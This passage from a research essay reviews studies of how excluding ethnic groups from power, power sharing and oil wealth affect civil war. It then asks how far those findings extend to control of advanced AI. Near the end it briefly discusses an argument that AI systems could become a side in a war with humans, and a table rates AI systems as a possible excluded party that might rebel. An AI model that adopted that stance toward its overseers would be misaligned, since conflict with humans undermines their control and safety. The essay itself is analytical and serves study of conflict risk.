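Rules on regional power had a much smaller effect. Each additional point on the index of these rules, which spans about three points, raised the share of people whose group has regional autonomy by less than one percentage point. The rules' effect on ethnic conflict through autonomy was barely statistically significant. For wars over territory, where the effect should be clearest, it fell just short of significance.

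### Central power and regional autonomy

Cederman, Hug and Wucherpfennig (2022) are more confident. In *Sharing Power, Securing Peace?*, they judge governments by their practice rather than their constitutions. They report robust evidence in the closing chapter, *Conclusions for Theory and Policy*, that sharing central power and granting regional autonomy both reduce conflict on average. Both seem to work best before violence first breaks out.

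Timing matters most for autonomy. Among groups that have never fought, autonomy alone lowers the risk of war. After a war, autonomy alone has no clear effect, but it works better if the group's leaders also hold office in the capital. In an earlier article, *Blood for Soil*, Cederman (2019) names Spain's Basques among the minorities that turned to violent separatism after governments refused smaller concessions. Spain granted the Basques autonomy in 1979, but the separatist group ETA killed more people in 1980 than in any other year. By then ETA had recruits and a network that did not depend on the original complaint.

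Governments may tend to grant autonomy when it helps least. In the study of formal rules, laws that gave regions more power increased ethnic groups' autonomy only in countries that had already had a war.

Cederman and his co-authors offer two explanations for the effect of power sharing, which Fontana (2023) describes in a review, *Institutional designs to manage ethnic diversity in conflict-affected states*. The first is that sharing power reduces grievance, which makes it harder for rebel organisers to persuade people that they must fight. The second is that it builds confidence after a conflict, because the sides learn to trust each other by governing together. The strong effect before any violence fits the first explanation better, since there is less need to rebuild trust.

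Leaders' self-interest would produce the same pattern. A minister has a salary, a budget and jobs to give supporters, and would lose them all by rebelling. Power sharing could keep the peace by satisfying a few dozen leaders, without changing how the rest of the group feels. Bormann and colleagues raise the related concern that government posts benefit leaders directly, but peace also depends on whether ordinary people gain protection from repression.

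Fontana objects that the book defines power sharing so broadly that it barely differs from coalition government. The results still support coalitions and regional autonomy as ways to prevent civil war, but they provide little evidence about the fuller package that many scholars call power sharing, which also includes vetoes and proportional shares of public jobs.

### Gurr's forecast

In the early 1990s, as Yugoslavia broke up, many writers expected ethnic war to spread. The journalist Robert Kaplan warned in 1994 of a "coming anarchy". In 2000, Gurr, the founder of the Minorities at Risk project, noted that ethnic war had been falling for several years and predicted that it would keep falling, because governments were ending discrimination, granting autonomy and sharing power. He also credited the spread of democracy and the work of international organisations.

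*Predicting the Decline of Ethnic Civil War* (Cederman, Gleditsch and Wucherpfennig 2016) checked the forecast against data up to 2013. The number of ethnic groups at war rose until the mid-1990s and then fell, despite a jump in new conflicts in 2011, when several groups in the south of Sudan took up arms. Governments also became more accommodating, and the excluded share of the population in the average country fell from 17.4 per cent in 1994 to 13.2 per cent in 2014.

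To link the two trends, researchers compared the years after a gain with the years without one, from 1994 to 2013, among groups that could still gain something.

| Change | Odds ratio for a new conflict | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| State stops discriminating against the group | 0.33 | 0.11 to 1.00 |
| Group gains regional autonomy | 0.66 | 0.17 to 2.6 |
| Group gains a share of central power | 0.26 | 0.10 to 0.68 |
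| Country becomes a full democracy | 0.15 | 0.04 to 0.62 |

Turning the 2010 result upside down would give an odds ratio of 1 divided by 3.4, or 0.29, for a group that moves from exclusion to government. The estimate here is 0.26, so the benefit of admission looks about as large as the harm of exclusion. At the average yearly risk for excluded groups, 0.66 per cent, admission would cut the chance of a rebellion within ten years from about 6 per cent to under 2. (The researchers put the fall at 20 per cent. That appears to mean percentage points, which would require groups with far more than the average risk.)

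If a ruler admitted a group and later expelled it, the researchers stopped counting it as admitted from then on, so any war that followed is attributed to exclusion and not to the attempt at inclusion. The ratio of 0.26 therefore applies to groups only while an arrangement lasts. It does not measure the full consequences of starting one, which matter to anyone advising a government.

They then forecast the wars of 2000 to 2013 using only data up to 1999. One model used each group's political status, and the other used the calendar year, to represent the pessimists' belief that war would keep rising. The first model's forecasts of the yearly number of groups at war were off by 16 per cent on average, and the second's by 51 per cent.

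This is a success for Gurr's reasoning, but the test was easy. The model based on status used the groups' actual status after 1999, which no forecaster in 1999 could have known. Both models also included how long each group had been at peace or at war. A model with only those two durations would have been a fairer comparison than one that assumes an endless rise.

Accommodation's contribution to the decline in rebellion can only be estimated roughly. According to Cederman, groups in rebellion made up about 3 per cent of the average country's population in the mid-1990s and about half that by 2019. The share excluded from power fell by about a quarter over a similar period. If rebellion had fallen in proportion to exclusion, inclusion would explain about half of the decline. It would explain more if governments had admitted the most dangerous groups first. Some of the decline also came from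 older wars ending, which autonomy and peacekeeping seem to have helped bring about. *Trends in Power Sharing and Conflict*, a chapter by Cederman and colleagues in the 2022 book, attributes the decline at least partly to accommodation, and the evidence does not support a much stronger claim.

### Since the forecast

The total number of conflicts has since reached record levels. Uppsala University (2025) counted 59 conflicts involving at least one state in 2023 and 61 in 2024, and Uppsala University (2026) counted 65 in 2025, the most since 1946. Thirteen of the 65 were wars, the most since 1992.

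Those totals include wars between states, which rose from two in 2023 to four in 2024 and eight in 2025. Without them, the count is 57 in each year. But *Conflict trends* (Rustad 2026) describes the 2025 total of 65 as six more than in any earlier year. UCDP must therefore have lowered its earlier totals, so conflict within states may have risen slightly. The Heidelberg Institute for International Conflict Research, which uses its own definitions, also found little change in the number of full-scale wars of all kinds, counting 27 in 2024 and 28 in 2025 (HIIK 2026).

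Even so, 57 conflicts within states is close to the old record for conflicts of every kind, which does not look like the continued decline that Gurr expected. The number is high partly because more countries now have several conflicts at once. According to Rustad, the 65 conflicts took place in 35 countries, and Myanmar had five. Many are fights with Islamist movements, which may have little to do with an ethnic group's share of the cabinet. The published totals do not separate ethnic wars from others, so they weaken Gurr's general optimism without refuting his claim about ethnic war. Researchers could settle this by matching the conflicts since 2014 to EPR's groups and checking whether rebellion increased where exclusion did.

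In 2019 Cederman warned that governments' commitment to sharing power had begun to weaken. He named Ethiopia, Iran, Pakistan and the Republic of the Congo as the diverse and still fairly peaceful countries most at risk. Ethiopia's civil war began the next year. Davies, Engström and colleagues report in *Organized violence 1989–2023, and the prevalence of organized crime groups* that it was the deadliest conflict in the world every year from 2020 until it ended. Tigrayan politicians had led Ethiopia's governing coalition for most of the period since 1991. They lost that position after Abiy Ahmed became prime minister in 2018, but kept control of their own region and its armed forces. The war fits the finding that autonomy without a share of central power is a weak safeguard, although only one of Cederman's four warnings was correct.

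### Arrangements that break down

Cederman and his co-authors list Rwanda, Yugoslavia, Zimbabwe and South Sudan as failures of power sharing, and Switzerland, South Africa and Indonesia as successes. In South Sudan, President Salva Kiir, a Dinka, dismissed his Nuer vice-president, Riek Machar, in July 2013, and soldiers loyal to the two men were at war by December. Machar later regained his post. The government put him under house arrest in March 2025, and HIIK classed the government's conflict with the opposition as a full war that year.

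Cederman, Gleditsch and Wucherpfennig found in *The Diffusion of Inclusion* that, since the Second World War, governments have moved from one-group rule to power sharing more often than the reverse. Those that gave up power sharing were more likely to be in regions where exclusion was common, though that result is less certain. Power sharing therefore doesn't usually break down, but the risk may be higher where neighbouring governments exclude ethnic groups.

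A breakdown can also leave a group more likely to fight than if it had never held office, since recently downgraded groups have about five times the odds of rebelling. The 2010 estimates allow a rough calculation of how long an arrangement must last to reduce the overall risk. If a secure partner's yearly risk is 0.33 per cent, a similar group that has always been excluded has a risk of about 1.1 per cent, and a newly expelled one about 5.5 per cent. Compared with constant exclusion, each year in government then lowers the risk by about 0.8 percentage points, and each year of heightened risk after an expulsion adds about 4.4. The arrangement must therefore survive for about 11 years to offset two years of heightened risk, and about 28 years to offset five.

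That is a long time in many of the countries concerned. It is the worst case, because it assumes that every arrangement ends in expulsion. If only half did, the required time would be roughly half as long. The calculation leaves out coups by partners in government, and including them would lengthen the required time. A short-lived coalition may still be worse than none, so outsiders have good reason not to press for one they expect to collapse within a few years.

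Groups that ruled alone can also fight after losing power, as happened in Syria. When Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, Alawites lost the control of the state that they had held for decades. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reported in 2026 that Alawite and Druze factions had clashed with the new government's security forces. The Alawites fit this pattern, but the Druze had no comparable position to lose and fought to keep the new army out of their home region.

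### Guaranteed seats and ethnic politics

Power sharing may also entrench the divisions it is meant to manage. If a constitution reserves seats by ethnic group, politicians need votes only from members of their own group. Rivals within the group can then compete by accusing one another of conceding too much to other groups, which political scientists call ethnic outbidding. PeaceRep (2023), a research programme on peace processes, warns that dividing power between groups can build a conflict into new institutions without resolving it.

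Fixed shares can also go out of date or exclude smaller groups. Lebanon's system gave Christians six seats in parliament for every five held by Muslims, based on a census from 1932. No government held another census, and by the 1970s most Lebanese were probably Muslim. In Bosnia, only a Bosniak, a Croat or a Serb can hold a seat in the three-member presidency. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2009 that this discriminated against two politicians, one Jewish and one Roma, who wanted to stand.

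There is little statistical evidence that reserved seats cause war. Bormann and colleagues found no harmful direct effect of formal power-sharing rules on any type of ethnic conflict, though few countries have such rules and the margin of error is wide.

Elisabeth King and Cyrus Samii studied the broader question of what happens when countries affected by conflict officially recognise ethnic groups. They expected recognition to reassure groups that fear one another, but also to help leaders mobilise people along ethnic lines. In Fontana's account of their results, recognition is especially good for peace when the leader comes from the largest group, because the other groups are smaller and the leader has less to fear from their mobilisation. Recognition can make ethnicity matter less in politics, and refusing it can have the opposite effect. But rulers can also use recognition to divide their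 opponents.

King and Samii's findings suggest that the harm depends on who governs and how rigid the rules are. Fiji's rule was more flexible because it allotted cabinet posts by a party's share of seats and never mentioned ethnicity. Hoddie (2017) compares power sharing with a more radical alternative, power dividing, which reserves nothing for any group. Power dividing protects minorities through individual rights and by splitting decisions among several bodies with different majorities. This avoids entrenching ethnic categories, but it offers little immediate security to a group that doesn't trust the courts.

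### Inclusion that rulers did not choose

Rulers seem to share power mainly with groups that threaten them, which would make published estimates understate how much sharing power prevents civil war. But a ruler may bring a group into government because relations are already improving, in which case peace would have followed anyway. Researchers could test whether inclusion itself brings peace by studying cases where something other than the ruler's judgement decides who enters government.

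Rules that grant cabinet posts to parties above a numerical threshold could help show whether sharing power prevents civil war. Fiji's threshold was a tenth of the seats, and South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 entitled any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly to a place in the cabinet. A party with 21 seats and one with 19 probably represent similar groups, but only the first is entitled to a cabinet post. If groups just above such thresholds had fewer armed clashes and coup attempts than groups just below, the difference would be hard to attribute to the ruler's goodwill. Few countries have used rules like these, so researchers would have to pool results from regional governments too.

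Researchers could also study governments that shared power under foreign pressure. In their study of diffusion, Cederman and colleagues found that a government is more likely to start sharing power if others in its world region already do. They think this is largely because international organisations and powerful states reward inclusion and punish exclusion. Hungarian minority parties entered governments in Romania in 1996 and in Slovakia in 1998, when both countries hoped to join the European Union. Researchers could test whether groups admitted under such pressure rebelled less than similar groups elsewhere. They would have to rule out other ways an inclusive region affects war, such as trade or fewer neighbours willing to arm rebels. They would also need countries with a serious risk of war, which neither Romania nor Slovakia had by then.

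Either test should count every group that the rule or the pressure should have brought into government, including those that received empty titles and those the ruler later expelled. Rebellions, coups and wars between partners in government should all count as failures. If the groups still fought less, and governments were no more likely to fall by force, inclusion would work even when rulers never wanted it. If peace came only where the ruler gave the groups real influence, outside pressure would have to continue long after the first cabinet took office.

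## Conflict over expected exclusion and over resources

Some groups have gone to war because they feared exclusion while their leaders still held office. EPR records who holds power in a given year, so it lists these groups as included, and their wars count as evidence against the link between exclusion and rebellion. EPR also does not measure how revenue is divided. A group can have ministers in the capital while the revenue from its own oil fields goes to other regions.

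### Counting a fear

Cederman and colleagues accept that fear of future domination fits their theory. In Yugoslavia and Bosnia, they write, fear of domination by coalition partners led to attempts at secession that turned violent. But they think no existing indicator can measure this fear without severe circularity. Leaders who are about to fight have an incentive to tell their followers that others will soon exclude them, and early skirmishes make more people afraid. A researcher who used speeches and newspapers to measure fear would therefore find most of it in places where war was already approaching.

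*Does Ethnopolitical Exclusion Cause Civil War Onset via Grievances?* leaves out expected exclusion, such as the Sunni fear of Shia rule in Iraq, for a different reason. Almost any group that fights to keep power can claim that it feared losing it. If such fears counted as grievances over exclusion, the theory would explain wars by groups in power as well as by excluded groups, and no war could contradict the theory.

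This is a good reason to reject a theory that accepts any fear a leader professes, but not to ignore expectations. An election result, a census or a date for independence can show that a group is about to lose power, whatever its leaders say. A theory based on such evidence would then have to predict which threatened groups fight.

Ignoring expectations could make exclusion look less dangerous than it is. If five of the ten secessionist onsets among partners in government in the 2010 data were attempts to escape expected exclusion, leaving them out would raise the raw ratio between excluded groups and partners from 2 to about 2.5. Exclusion could instead look more dangerous than it is if a group's leaders leave government to prepare for war, because coders may then record the group as excluded before the fighting starts.

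### Why a future minority distrusts promises

In the 1990s, James Fearon argued that the majority and the minority in a new state can face a commitment problem, like the one between a ruler and his allies. A new state often has a weak army, so the minority has a better chance of winning a war at the start than it will later.

Suppose control of the state is worth 100 and each side loses 10 by fighting. The minority has a 50 per cent chance of winning now, but only 20 per cent once the state has built an army. War now is worth 40 to the minority (50 − 10), so if the majority offered it 45, both sides would do better than by fighting. But once the army exists, war is worth only 10 to the minority (20 − 10), and the majority can cut the minority's share to 10 without provoking a rebellion.

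Let $p_{\text{now}}$ and $p_{\text{later}}$ be the minority's chances of winning, $S$ the value of the state, and $b$ whatever the minority gains from peace before the majority can break its promise. In this simplified version, the minority fights at once if

$$(p_{\text{now}}-p_{\text{later}})\,S > b.$$

In the example, the minority would have to gain at least 30 from peace before the army was ready. A sincere promise from the majority does not solve the problem, because a later government may not keep it.

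On its own, the argument predicts more wars than have occurred. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 25 million Russians were left outside Russia. In Estonia, about a third of residents, most of them Russian speakers, had no citizenship in 1992 and could not vote in that year's parliamentary election. Russian troops stayed until 1994, so the minority would probably have had a better chance in a fight then than later. It did not rebel, perhaps because Estonia offered better living standards than Russia and a route to citizenship, which would make $b$ large.

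### The Bosnian Serbs in 1992

Serbs were the largest people in Yugoslavia but only about 31 per cent of Bosnia's population. After the elections of 1990, the main Serb, Muslim and Croat parties governed Bosnia together. Independence would leave the Serbs in a state where Muslims and Croats together could outvote them. In October 1991, Muslim and Croat deputies passed a declaration of sovereignty after Serb deputies had walked out. Most Serbs boycotted the referendum on independence in early 1992.

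The timing of the Bosnian war fits Fearon's argument. In the spring of 1992 the Bosnian Serbs could still count on the much stronger Yugoslav army. Bosnia's leader, Alija Izetbegović, also gave them reason to doubt his promises. According to *Does Ethnopolitical Exclusion Cause Civil War Onset via Grievances?*, he agreed early that year to give the country's ethnic communities autonomy and soon went back on the agreement.

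But the Serb leaders had set up their own parliament before the agreement, so they were not simply reacting to a broken promise. Serbs also provoked Bosnian forces in the hope that the Yugoslav army would step in. Within months, Serb forces held well over half of Bosnia and had killed or driven out much of the non-Serb population there. Leaders who wanted only protection from being outvoted did not need to do that. A plan to seize territory while the army was available explains the war's timing just as well as fear of being outvoted does, and it also explains the expulsions. Fear probably helps explain why many ordinary Serbs followed their leaders, but it explains the leaders' aims less well.

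Bosnia also shows that a group's classification can depend heavily on the date chosen. The 2010 study describes the Bosnian Serbs as coalition partners who feared domination, while the 2025 study includes them among excluded groups. They went from one position to the other within months.

### The secession of the American South

White southerners were far from excluded in 1860. Southern slaveholders had held the presidency for about 49 of the previous 72 years, and southerners were a majority on the Supreme Court. That November, Abraham Lincoln won the presidency without carrying any slave states. His Republican Party wanted to keep slavery out of the western territories. Seven states declared their secession before he took office in March 1861, so they were responding to what they expected his government to do.

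Lincoln promised not to interfere with slavery where it already existed. Just before his inauguration, Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have barred it from ever abolishing slavery in the states. None of the seven states that had seceded came back. The free states had more people and were growing faster, and slaveholders expected most new western states to be free as well, so any guarantee would depend on a free-state majority that was likely to grow. As in Fearon's argument, waiting looked worse to slaveholders than seceding at once.

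If expected loss of power drove secession, the states with the most to lose should have seceded first. The 1860 census provides a measure of these potential losses that the war could not have influenced.

| States | Enslaved share of the population, 1860 | Response |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Mississippi, Florida, Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana, Texas | 47% | Seceded before Lincoln took office |
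| Virginia, Arkansas, North Carolina, Tennessee | 29% | Seceded after fighting began in April 1861 |
| Delaware, Maryland, Kentucky, Missouri | 14% | Stayed in the Union |

All fifteen slave states faced the same change of president, but they differed in how much they expected to lose from it. These differences are better evidence than secessionists' speeches, but there are only fifteen states, and those with the most slavery were also mostly the farthest from northern armies.

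The American Civil War fits the definition of ethnic conflict only loosely. White southerners and white northerners mostly shared a language, a religion and British ancestry, so EPR's coders would probably have put them in one group. The roughly four million enslaved people were the ones excluded on ethnic grounds, and nobody began the war on their behalf. White southern leaders feared losing the power to keep them enslaved. A group can therefore fight because it expects to lose power, even though nobody has wronged it, so evidence that this fear predicts war would not show that the group had a just complaint.

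### Oil in an excluded group's territory

Exclusion from wealth is easier to observe than fear, because researchers can map where oil lies and which group lives there. In *Political Exclusion, Oil, and Ethnic Armed Conflict*, Asal, Findley and colleagues (2014) used data for 1946 to 2005, combining EPR's codes for access to power with the location of oil. They used logistic regressions to estimate the risk that a conflict would begin in each group's settlement area. Exclusion alone raised the risk, and oil in the territory of an excluded group raised it further.

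That result does not show whether exclusion makes oil more dangerous. Suppose a group that shares power and has no oil has a yearly risk of conflict of 0.3 per cent, exclusion triples the risk, and oil doubles it for included and excluded groups alike. An excluded group with oil then has a risk of 1.8 per cent. Only a risk clearly above that would show that exclusion increases the effect of oil. Philipp Hunziker and Lars-Erik Cederman argue in *No Extraction without Representation* that exclusion does make oil more dangerous, because people resent a government that takes their region's oil while denying them a say.

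In *How Ethnicity Conditions the Effect of Oil and Gas on Civil Conflict*, Basedau and Pierskalla (2013) tested whether the political status of local ethnic groups changes the effect of oil and gas on conflict in Africa, using data from 1990 to 2010. They divided the continent into small grid cells and recorded whether each had oil or gas, whether fighting occurred there, and what political status the local ethnic group had. Oil and exclusion were each associated with more conflict, but they found no strong evidence that exclusion amplified the effect of oil. Oil was, however, clearly associated with less conflict where the local group had a monopoly on national power.

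One proposed explanation for the result is that ruling groups use oil money to buy support and pay for repression, and guard their oil regions closely. In Angola's civil war, Cuban troops protected the government's oil facilities. A simpler explanation may account for part of the result. A ruling group has no reason to rebel against its own government, so any fighting on its land must come from others. The grid also shows where people fought but not which group they fought for, and rebels from elsewhere may attack an oil field for money.

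On this evidence, oil affects the risk of civil war even where the local group is not excluded from power. The effect occurs mainly where that group does not control the state, whether it is a junior partner with a few ministries or has no power at all.

Oil also seems to affect what groups fight for. In *Mineral production, territory, and ethnic rebellion*, Jason Sorens used worldwide data on local mineral production and found that groups with more mineral wealth fought more often over territory and less often over control of the central government. The total value of the minerals mattered, not whether they were oil or diamonds. According to Basedau and Pierskalla's summary of the study, the two effects cancel out, so mineral wealth does not change the overall risk of civil conflict.

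Cassidy (2015), in *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development*, also found no evidence that oil production increases internal armed conflict or coup attempts in countries overall. Comparing countries by how much oil they produce can mislead, because companies may avoid drilling where they expect a war. Cassidy instead used the location of sedimentary basins, the geological formations where oil can form, which governments cannot choose. Oil could still make some groups more likely to fight without increasing conflict in the country as a whole, because it may make conflict less likely in the home regions of ruling groups and lead other groups to fight one kind of war instead of another.

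Mayoral and Ray (2016) argue in *Groups in Conflict* that small groups tend to fight over oil and large ones over political power, and their worldwide data largely support this. A billion dollars of oil revenue is worth 1,000 dollars a head to a group of a million people but only 100 to a group of ten million. Having members in government, by contrast, can benefit everyone in the group, whatever its size. The 2010 study's finding that larger groups rebel more may therefore apply less to wars over resources.

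### Greed, grievance and autonomy

Peace Science Digest's *Oil, Terrorism, and Insurgency in the Middle East and North Africa* summarises a study by Axel Dreher and Merle Kreibaum of 118 ethnopolitical groups in 13 countries from 1980 to 2004. Groups in oil-rich regions were more likely to turn to insurgency, especially if they had some autonomy or foreign support. Economic discrimination doubled the probability of terrorism but was not linked to insurgency. Groups that took part in government were more likely to choose nonviolent methods.

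The digest concludes that greed is a more important motive than grievance in these wars, but the evidence does not clearly separate the two. A group that wants the revenue from oil under its own land may want to be rich or may think that others are taking what belongs to it, and it would fight in the same places either way.

*Oil, Greed, and Grievances in the Middle East and North Africa*, an account of the same research, argues that groups with autonomy are more likely to fight for independence if they expect the oil to pay for their future state. But autonomy can also remove a reason to fight, because it lets a local government deal with complaints about extraction, such as pollution.

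A group's share of revenue can change greatly without any change in who sits in the cabinet. At independence in 1960, Nigeria's regions kept half of the mining revenue from their land. Later governments cut the producing areas' share to 1.5 per cent by the 1980s, and the 1999 constitution raised it to at least 13 per cent. Militants in the oil-producing Niger Delta nonetheless stepped up their attacks in 2006. A rise from a very low share may not satisfy people who remember a much larger one. Testing this worldwide would require yearly data on each region's legal share of revenue and on what its government actually received.

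### Oil still in the ground

Some groups have rebelled before anyone had sold the oil or gas found in their region. Chevron found oil in southern Sudan in the late 1970s, and President Jaafar Nimeiri's government then tried to redraw the internal border to put the fields in the north. War began in 1983, but Sudan did not export oil until 1999. In the Indonesian province of Aceh, a large gas field was discovered in 1971, and the Free Aceh Movement declared independence in 1976, before the gas plant had shipped anything.

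Expected wealth was only one cause of these rebellions. In Sudan, Nimeiri also abolished the South's autonomous government in 1983, and a recent loss of power is itself a strong predictor of rebellion. Aceh had already rebelled in the 1950s. Its rising of 1976 was small, but the movement that began it fought on a much larger scale from 1989, after a decade of gas exports.

Fearon's argument applies to resources too. A government can promise a region half of its future oil revenue, but the region is less able to punish a broken promise once the government has built the pipeline and stationed troops along it. A group may therefore have most reason to fight between the discovery of oil and the start of production.

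In the best-known estimate of how oil discoveries affect conflict, the economists Yu-Hsiang Lei and Guy Michaels found that discoveries of giant oil fields raised the incidence of internal armed conflict by about 5 to 8 percentage points, with a larger effect in countries that had recently had conflicts or coups. But the discoveries also raised oil production, so the estimate does not separate fighting over expected wealth from fighting over income already coming in.

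The available maps make it difficult to separate conflicts over expected oil and gas from conflicts over current production. PETRODATA, a worldwide data set of oil and gas fields, gives a discovery date for 540 of its 891 entries and a production date for only 309. Researchers could start with the fields that have both dates and count only the conflicts that began between them. They could then compare these fields with places where companies drilled and found nothing, since people there had similar hopes before the drilling. Until someone does this for groups with different access to power, the evidence that people fight for a share of oil or gas that nobody has yet produced consists mainly of cases like Sudan and Aceh, which are known because they ended in war.

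## How far the finding applies to control of advanced AI and future resources

People have gone to war over oil that nobody had yet sold, so they might also fight over advanced AI, which could bring its owners far more wealth and power. A few companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, build the most capable AI models. Most people have little say in what these companies build or who will share the proceeds.

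No researcher on ethnic exclusion appears to have extended the finding to AI. Doing so is an untested inference whose value depends on how closely the two situations match. But a few writers on AI have drawn on other research about war.

### Arguments from civil war to AI

In *Could Artificial General Intelligence Adoption Start a Civil War in America?* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), Timothy Heath of the research organisation RAND relies on Peter Turchin and Jack Goldstone, who study why states collapse. They emphasise two conditions, stagnant or falling living standards for most people and "elite overproduction", where far more people want elite positions than can have them. Elites who miss out have money and contacts in the army and the government, and can lead a discontented public. Heath thinks living standards for most Americans are already stagnant or falling, and that AI able to replace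 lawyers, programmers and financial analysts would quickly worsen elite overproduction. He cites Turchin and Goldstone's warning that about 75 per cent of past societies with both conditions suffered civil war, revolution or some other collapse.

That 75 per cent is hard to apply to a rich modern democracy, and it is too high if historians noticed these societies partly because they collapsed. A lawyer who loses a job to AI also loses income and standing, but not a share of executive power, so EPR would record no change. Still, Heath's argument resembles one of the strongest findings on ethnic groups, which is that they are much more likely to rebel when they have just lost power. If the resemblance holds, displaced insiders are more dangerous than the general public.

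*Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2025), by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, treats AI systems themselves as a possible side in a war. Using the bargaining model behind Fearon's commitment problem, Goldstein argues that AI systems and humans would be especially likely to misjudge each other's strength and distrust each other's promises. He also draws on Roger Petersen's work on ethnic violence to suggest that rapid changes in what AI can do might provoke the same kind of fear as a change in the status of ethnic groups.

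*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines whether civil wars and other smaller conflicts make AI more dangerous, for instance because governments under attack rush unsafe systems into use. It does not examine whether exclusion from AI starts wars.

### Which excluded parties the finding could cover

EPR covers groups inside a state, so it does not apply to governments without leading AI models, such as Brazil's, which cannot rebel against the United States. Theories of war between states are a better guide here, and they point to a different danger. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that a blockade or invasion of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, could end the West's advantage in AI. Fearon's commitment problem may help to explain such a war, but the odds ratio of 3.4 for excluded ethnic groups does not apply to it.

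The finding might also apply to three other parties: people inside a leading country who oppose how companies develop AI, groups whose values may get no share of future wealth, and AI systems. The table gives a rough judgement, for late 2026, of whether each party meets the conditions that turn exclusion into rebellion.

| Condition | Opponents of AI in the United States | Groups whose values may get no share | AI systems |
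|---|---|---|---|
| Shared identity | Weak | Strong for some faiths and nations | Unclear |
| Visible better-placed group | Yes | Not yet | Yes, humans |
| A state to blame | Partly | Not yet | Partly, through property law |
| Numbers | Enough, but scattered | Varies widely | Potentially very large |
| Weak coercive capacity | No | Not in leading countries | No |
| Erratic government response | Partly | No | No |

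### Opponents of AI in the United States

Dislike of AI does not give people a common identity. An NBC poll in March 2026 found that unfavourable views of AI outweighed favourable ones by 44 points among people aged 18 to 34, while men over 50 were slightly favourable. Age and sex divide families rather than communities, so they do not supply the networks of kin and neighbours through which ethnic rebels recruit. *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), published by the extremism research network GNET, describes hostility to technology among insurrectionary anarchists, violent environmentalists and eco-fascists. These movements would not fight for the same government, even if they attacked the same data centre.

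The better-placed group is easy to see, since the founders and investors of AI companies are among the richest people in the world. The Soufan Center's security briefing *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) reports that people posting against AI online express growing frustration with companies and governments that seem indifferent to the consequences, and concern that wealth will become more concentrated.

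An excluded ethnic group can blame the president who chose the cabinet, but a worker whose job disappears because of AI may blame the employer, the AI company, Congress or China, and often no single person made the decision. Data centres are the closest AI parallel to ethnic exclusion in this respect, because named local officials vote to approve them. Federal officials have also begun to side publicly with the industry, which could make the state a clearer target for blame than it was a few years ago.

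A rebellion would not need many people. Fearon and Laitin think 500 to 2,000 guerrillas can sustain a war, and if one American adult in 100,000 were ready to fight, there would be about 2,700. But they would be strangers scattered across the country, with no homeland and no neighbouring country willing to shelter them.

The United States also has ample coercive capacity. Fearon and Laitin estimated that a rich country has about a 1 per cent chance of a new civil war within ten years. If exclusion from decisions about AI multiplied the odds by 3.4, as exclusion from government does for ethnic groups, the chance would still be only about 3 per cent.

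### Polls, laws and lawsuits

Rebellion usually starts after a government has refused peaceful demands. Americans who want limits on AI have made many such demands, and officials, courts and companies have met some of them.

Public opinion on AI is unsettled. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*, reports that 52 per cent of Americans are worried about AI. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a preprint by political scientists, finds that many people fear losing their jobs but a majority seems optimistic about AI's overall effect. Answers vary with age group and question wording. People who disagree this much about whether they have a grievance are far from making collective demands for a share of power.

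In 2025 AI companies lobbied for a ten-year ban on state laws regulating AI, and the Senate removed the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. California then required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Industry figures have since put more than $100 million into a political fund that supports candidates friendly to the industry. The industry's opponents therefore face rich adversaries, but they have not been shut out of the legislature.

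Lawsuits have won some people a share of the money. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to authors whose books it had copied from pirate libraries. Local opposition had also blocked or delayed $64 billion of data centre projects by early 2025, according to Data Center Watch, a project that tracks such campaigns.

In China, the other leading country, citizens cannot vote the government out, and courts rarely rule against it on matters it cares about. Grievances over AI would have fewer peaceful outlets there, but the state's reach into every neighbourhood makes armed organisation very hard. On the opportunity view, rebellion is unlikely in both countries, even though only one offers much redress.

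### Violence so far

In April 2026 someone fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Four days later a 20-year-old allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and then threatened to burn down the company's offices. Investigators found writings by the suspect warning that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reported in September that protesters had wrecked an AI laboratory and left graffiti calling on people to burn data centres. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes threats against local officials and arrests of residents at public meetings.

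None of this comes close to UCDP's threshold for civil war, and a lone attacker who kills a company executive does not count towards it. ACLED, which monitors political violence, reports in its *United States and Canada Overview* (2026) that individuals with easy access to firearms have consistently been behind the violence against American political figures. McCabe (2026) accordingly considers the risk of terrorism in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*

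GNET cites a survey study that found a robust association between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. This does not show that the fear causes the support, since distrustful people may be prone to both. Telling a pollster that violence is justified is also very different from joining an armed group. The conflict data cover organised fighting, so there is no good statistical basis for predicting how often exclusion leads individuals to attack. Such attacks could become much more common without making civil war more likely.

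### How the authorities have responded

Indiscriminate state violence helped turn several excluded groups to rebellion, so how the authorities respond to protests matters as much as the protests. Sledge and Biddle obtained a document showing that Philadelphia police scan social media for posts opposing AI data centres (*Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI*, 2026). Klippenstein reported that President Trump had blamed opposition to AI on China (*Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"*, 2026). The same week, the Justice Department warned that anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals in public, even at a demonstration, must notify the government or risk prosecution.

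Boguslaw (2026) found in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* that industry groups had lobbied for months to have AI companies and federal police exchange more information about American citizens. Krištopaitytė reported that Anthropic was building a system to monitor activism against AI.

These measures are far milder than the massacres and mass arrests that preceded the wars in Darfur or Kosovo, so the statistical results on state killing cannot be applied to them. Like that repression, though, they place peaceful critics under the same suspicion as the few who are violent. Combined with the concessions that legislatures and councils have made, they amount to an inconsistent response. But inconsistency was dangerous in Chechnya because the separatists already held territory and weapons when Russia's show of force failed, and American critics of AI hold neither.

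### For and against the analogy

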